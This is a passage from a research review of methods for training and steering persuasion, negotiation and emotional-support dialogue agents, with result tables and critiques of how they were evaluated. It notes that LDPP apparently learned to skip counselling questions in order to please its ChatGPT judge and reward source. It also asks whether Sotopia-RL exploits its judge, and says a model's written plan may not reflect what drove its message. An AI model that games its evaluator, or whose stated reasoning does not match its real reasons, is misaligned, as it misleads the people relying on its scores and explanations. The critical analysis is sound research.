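With τ = 1, a strategy one point better than expected gets a weight of 2.72, and one a point worse gets 0.37. The P-Former is trained with similar weights, so the wording of good moves also counts for more.

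LDPP is also a form of steering, and it differs from Dialogue Action Tokens mainly in where the actions come from. A person can look up which recorded replies use a given LDPP vector, but the 64 numbers in a Dialogue Action Tokens action aren't linked to any example replies.

The table shows success rates within ten turns, as judged by ChatGPT. All rows but the last use Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model. "Imitation" means retraining a small set of added weights on the recorded dialogues, and its row shows the better of two versions.

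| System | Emotional support | Charity persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Imitation | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| PPDPP | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| LDPP without the third stage | 62.3% | 57.0% |
| LDPP | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| ChatGPT, ordinary prompt | 81.0% | 46.0% |

Nearly all of LDPP's advantage comes from the third stage, so discovering strategies isn't enough without learning which ones work. He et al. attribute the gain to better planning, but the third stage also trains the P-Former, so better wording may explain part of it.

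People saw a much smaller advantage for LDPP. Three annotators compared 50 of its emotional support dialogues with 50 by the imitation model, and preferred LDPP overall in 26% of cases and the imitation model in 18%. On identifying the user's problem, they preferred LDPP in only 6% and the imitation model in 32%. He et al. observed that LDPP rarely asked for details and moved quickly to suggestions, which could raise its success rate with the judge. ChatGPT was that judge and also supplied the rewards in training, which had taught LDPP not to ask the questions that a good counsellor asks first.

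The method is "simulation-free" only in training, since the test used a simulated user. For charity persuasion, ChatGPT wrote most of the training dialogues, expanding the set from 817 to 5,579.

### Writing down the partner's state of mind

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, had models write a short note on what both speakers believe, want, intend, feel and know before writing each message. A model playing a buyer might write, "She has to leave on Saturday and worries about being left with the bicycle."

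They first tried this with a prompt alone, then trained models to write more useful notes. The training used openings of Sotopia conversations, at most four turns long. For each opening, the model wrote two notes and two possible messages for each note. A second model played the partner for up to four more turns, and a third scored how well both speakers had reached their goals. The best notes and messages became training examples. The trained system, called ToMA, does not simulate future turns when it is in use.

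The table gives goal scores on the 14 hard Sotopia scenarios. Each conversation was between two copies of the same system, and the score is the average for both.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompted to write notes | Trained on messages only | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 5.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 | 5.86 | 5.70 | 6.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.85 | 5.68 |

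Prompting alone did about as well as training on successful messages, and produced between a third and well over half of ToMA's total gain. It also raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-5-nano, from 6.24 to 6.67. On the full set of 90 scenarios, it helped the 7B model less, raising its score only from 7.26 to 7.30. A steering method that beats an ordinary prompt may therefore not beat one that asks for such a note.

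Hwang and colleagues also varied the maximum conversation length from 5 to 20 turns. With the ordinary prompt, scores fell as conversations got longer, apparently because the model kept repeating its arguments. ToMA's scores kept rising. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as long-horizon planning, but a model that had only learned not to repeat itself would also gain from extra turns.

The training rewarded good outcomes for both speakers, which isn't always what a negotiator wants. When the 7B version of ToMA faced untrained partners of four sizes, its own goal score was higher than the prompted model's by 0.55, 0.15 and 0.37 points in three cases and level in the fourth. On average, these gains are smaller than the 0.46-point lead over the prompted model in the table.

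Written planning doesn't always help a stronger model. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three planning prompts on GPT-5.5: one had it choose a strategy first, another had it analyse the dialogue's progress, and the third had it ask for expert advice. All three scored lower than an ordinary prompt in bargaining (0.433 to 0.457, compared with 0.484), but two scored higher in emotional support. A capable model may already do what the prompt asks, in which case the extra text is mostly a distraction.

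### Retraining with credit for single messages

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the model needs neither a planner nor extra text during a conversation. However, it is difficult to tell which messages made a conversation succeed.

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each completed conversation and assign every message a share between 0 and 1. A message's reward is the conversation's final score multiplied by that share. If the conversation scored 8, a question with a share of 0.75 gets a reward of 6, and a greeting with a share of 0.25 gets 2. They calculated rewards this way for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, then averaged the three.

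A second model learned to predict these rewards from only the conversation up to that message. Its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained to imitate conversations by GPT-4o. Each update concerns a single message, but its reward reflects later turns because GPT-4o was given the whole conversation, including the ending, when it assigned the shares. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each message without the rest of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69 on the hard scenarios, no better than imitation alone at 6.76. It scored 7.81 when GPT-4o was given the whole conversation.

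They argue that the model didn't achieve this by exploiting the judge, because the improvement persisted with five different judges and five different partners. Human raters ranked the systems in the same order but found smaller gains. GPT-4o scored the model 0.97 points above *SOTOPIA-π*, the earlier method of training on highly rated conversations, while people scored it 0.48 above. Combining three kinds of reward instead of using goal completion alone raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 points and the human score by only 0.09.

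*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4o's judgment of credit with a calculation. It takes many subsets of the model's messages, each kept with the partner's replies to them. For each subset, it simulates two continuations to the end of the conversation and averages their scores to get a value *v*. A message's credit is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to *v* over all the orders in which the messages could be added.

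Suppose a buyer has two messages, and *v* is 2 with neither message, 3 with only the question, 5 with only the offer and 8 with both. The question adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the offer, so its credit is the average, 2. The offer adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the question, so its credit is 4. The question gets more credit than the 1 point it adds by itself because it makes the offer more valuable.

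Computing every subset would take too long, so Feng and colleagues sample them. A conversation with eight messages by the model needs 98 subsets and 196 simulated continuations, but only when preparing the rewards. In use, the model needs the same compute as any other 7B model. However, deleting messages can leave conversations that make little sense. If the buyer's question and the seller's answer are removed, a later promise of Friday collection has no context, and the simulated seller may react more to that gap than to the offer.

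Feng and colleagues report a score of 7.18 for their model on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, against 6.68 for Sotopia-RL, which they ran from the official code on their own, limited hardware. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, so the gap between its two runs is almost as large as the improvement Feng and colleagues claim. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, their model led by only 0.10, and its score was 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro than with Claude. Five human experts rated its messages as more strategic than Sotopia-RL's (4.06 compared with 3.41 out of 5), but that doesn't measure how often it reached its goals.

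They also found that models built for long reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored lower than some ordinary models, and suggest that social skill needs something other than analysis. Those models are now old, and Yu and colleagues cite AMPO as a counterexample. This system, trained to adapt its written reasoning to social situations, scored 7.50 on the hard scenarios, using more than 640 tokens per message. Training a model to reason about social tasks may help where general reasoning doesn't.

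### Knowing what the partner is worried about

All these methods try to make better use of what the conversation reveals. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, found that information about the customer mattered more in sales calls. Their simulated customers are restaurant owners or couriers whom a food-delivery company wants to recruit for a programme. Each has three to six hidden concerns, such as cost, and becomes more willing to join only as the agent resolves them.

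Neither sixteen attempts nor ordinary reinforcement learning on the final outcome improved small models' results much. Telling the models the customer's concerns improved them a lot. A deployed agent can't see those concerns, so Zhang and colleagues use them only in training. They run the same model twice on each conversation, first with the concerns in its prompt and then without, and train the second version to match the first's next-token probabilities. If the first version mentions fees because its prompt lists them as a concern, the second learns to bring up fees in similar conversations.

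A second part of the training rewards the final outcome and adjusts each turn's credit based on whether the customer's willingness rose or fell. The table shows how often restaurant owners accepted after different kinds of training.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Final outcome only | 28.0% |
| Final outcome and changes in willingness | 34.5% |
| Imitating a 32B model that can't see the concerns | 32.8% |
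| Imitating itself with the concerns visible | 38.7% |
| Full method | 46.3% |

A small model with access to the customer's concerns was a better teacher than a model eight times its size without that access. Training by imitation alone also made the agent pushy. It received the highest ratings for taking the initiative but attended less to what the customer had just said. Adding rewards for changes in the customer's willingness corrected this.

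The simulator's design makes the main result less surprising. Its customers can't accept until the agent has addressed enough of their concerns, so an agent that knows those concerns was bound to do well. The test customers were new, but their concerns came from the same list of 89 that the researchers used in training. The model may have learned which objections restaurant owners usually have, without learning to find out what worries a particular owner. Acceptance also depended heavily on which model played the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in that role, untrained agents almost never succeeded, although training improved results with all six simulators.

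The method that Ma and colleagues published in September 2026 also gives its simulated users a hidden state, made up of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. The simulator saves this state before each turn, so training can return to the same moment and try something else. The agent first writes a strategy label, such as one for asking a question, and then the message. From a saved moment, the system tries two strategies with two wordings each and plays every conversation to the end. It can then split the credit:

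Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

V is the expected result before the agent chooses a strategy, U after it has chosen one, and Q after the wording is fixed too. If the agent's strategy is to ask a question and these values are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50, the strategy raised the expected result by 0.15 and the clumsy wording lowered it by 0.05. A single score for the whole message would combine these into a gain of 0.10 and hide the loss from the wording.

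Reinforcement learning with separate values for strategy and wording raised Qwen3-14B's bargaining score from 0.440 after imitation to 0.491, about level with the best GPT-5.5 system at 0.489. The score is 1 if the buyer gets the target price and 0 if there is no deal. Without the separate values, reinforcement learning left the model worse than imitation alone. The share of information-seeking moves in bargaining rose from 14.2% to 19.8%, so reward led to more questions here, unlike in LDPP. In charity persuasion, the gain over imitation was only four points on 100 test cases, which could easily be chance.

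In bargaining, people who compared the dialogues found the trained model more persuasive but less natural than GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both played the users and judged the results. Ma and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether the improvements carry over to real conversations.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Access to the main model | Extra cost per turn | Are later turns evaluated? | Can a person inspect the plan? |
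|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | Text only | Many simulated messages | Yes, before each message | Yes, as simulated dialogue |
| SCOPE | Text only | About a second of search, plus writing the candidates | Yes, before each message | Only the candidates' scores |
| PPDPP | Text only | One run of a small planner | In training | The next strategy |
| LDPP | Inserting vectors into the input | Two small networks | In training | Partly, through similar recorded replies |
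| Dialogue Action Tokens | Hidden states and inserting vectors | A small planner, plus rereading the conversation | In training, over three rounds | No |
| Constant steering vector | Hidden states | Almost none | No | No plan to inspect |
| ToMA | Weights | A written note | In training, up to four turns | Yes, as text |
| Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR | Weights | None | In training | No |
| Hidden-concerns method | Weights | None | In training | No |
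| Cognitive-state method | Weights | A strategy label | In training | The next strategy |

Only the two search methods evaluate possible later turns during the conversation. The trained methods rely on what usually followed similar moments in training, which takes less computation than search but makes them less able to cope with an unusual partner.

A model's readable plan may not be what produced its message. A ToMA model could write a note that the seller is in a hurry and then send a message it would have sent anyway. Editing the note and checking whether the message changes would show whether the note affected the message.

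### Why the published scores don't form a ranking

The same untrained model can get very different scores on the same scenarios. Playing against itself on Sotopia's 14 hard scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.26 for goal completion in Hwang and colleagues' study, judged by GPT-5-mini, and 6.21 in Feng and colleagues' table, judged by GPT-4o. The difference of 0.95 is nearly as large as ToMA's whole improvement. Combining the two tables would make ToMA, at 6.32, seem hardly better than an untrained model.

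Scores also depend on the conversation partner. Sotopia-RL scored 7.81 with a model trained to imitate GPT-4o, and 7.17 with GPT-4o itself. Averages can also cover different dimensions, since Hwang and colleagues average three of Sotopia's seven and the scores for Dialogue Action Tokens average all of them.

Conversation length may change which system scores higher. Dialogue Action Tokens used three rounds per conversation, while Sotopia allows up to 20 turns. In ToMA's test, longer conversations lowered the untrained model's score and raised the trained one's, so a short test would have understated the benefit of training. A steering method tested over three rounds might do better or worse over 20 turns, depending on whether its edits accumulate.

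Charity persuasion has the same problem. PPDPP succeeds 74.5% of the time in the comparison by He and colleagues but 46.3% in the one by Wang and colleagues, which lists a different base model and compiles results from several papers. The PPDPP row in Wang and colleagues' table also seems to be partly mislabelled, because its emotional support figures match those that He and colleagues obtained with a 1.8B model, but the table lists a 13B one.

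### A direct comparison with steering

Yu and colleagues tested Dialogue Action Tokens and several competing methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as both conversation partner and judge. Feng and colleagues list the same scores for Dialogue Action Tokens in this setting, to two decimal places, so the two papers probably report the same experiment. The table combines the two papers' goal scores on the hard scenarios.

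| Added to Qwen2.5-7B | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.90 |
| PPDPP | 6.76 |
| Dialogue Action Tokens | 6.78 |
| Sotopia-RL, run by Feng and colleagues | 6.68 |
| Sotopia-RL, run by its authors | 7.17 |
| SAVOIR | 7.18 |

Steering raised the score by 0.88 points, about 70% of the gain that Yu and colleagues got from retraining and slightly more than Feng and colleagues got by retraining a model in the same way. PPDPP, which gives the model an instruction in words, did as well as steering, which suggests that the vectors gave no advantage over plain language. On these scenarios, the steered model did not outscore GPT-4o, which scored 6.97 in the same role.

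When each system played against a copy of itself, steering helped much less. Feng and colleagues list 6.21 for the untrained model, 6.39 for Dialogue Action Tokens, 6.63 for PPDPP and 7.93 for SAVOIR. Retraining therefore has a clearer lead there, though a pair of retrained models may also have learned habits that suit each other. (Their figure for Sotopia-RL in this setting, 7.81, is identical to the one Yu and colleagues obtained with the imitation-trained partner, so it may not come from self-play at all.)

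Using GPT-4o as the judge may also favour retraining. Both retrained models started by imitating GPT-4o's conversations, and GPT-4o then judged the results. People scored Sotopia-RL's model at 5.89, while GPT-4o scored it at 7.81. Neither paper reports human goal scores for the steered model. If GPT-4o overrates models trained on its own conversations and judgments more than it overrates steered ones, the real gap between retraining and steering could be smaller than the one in the table.
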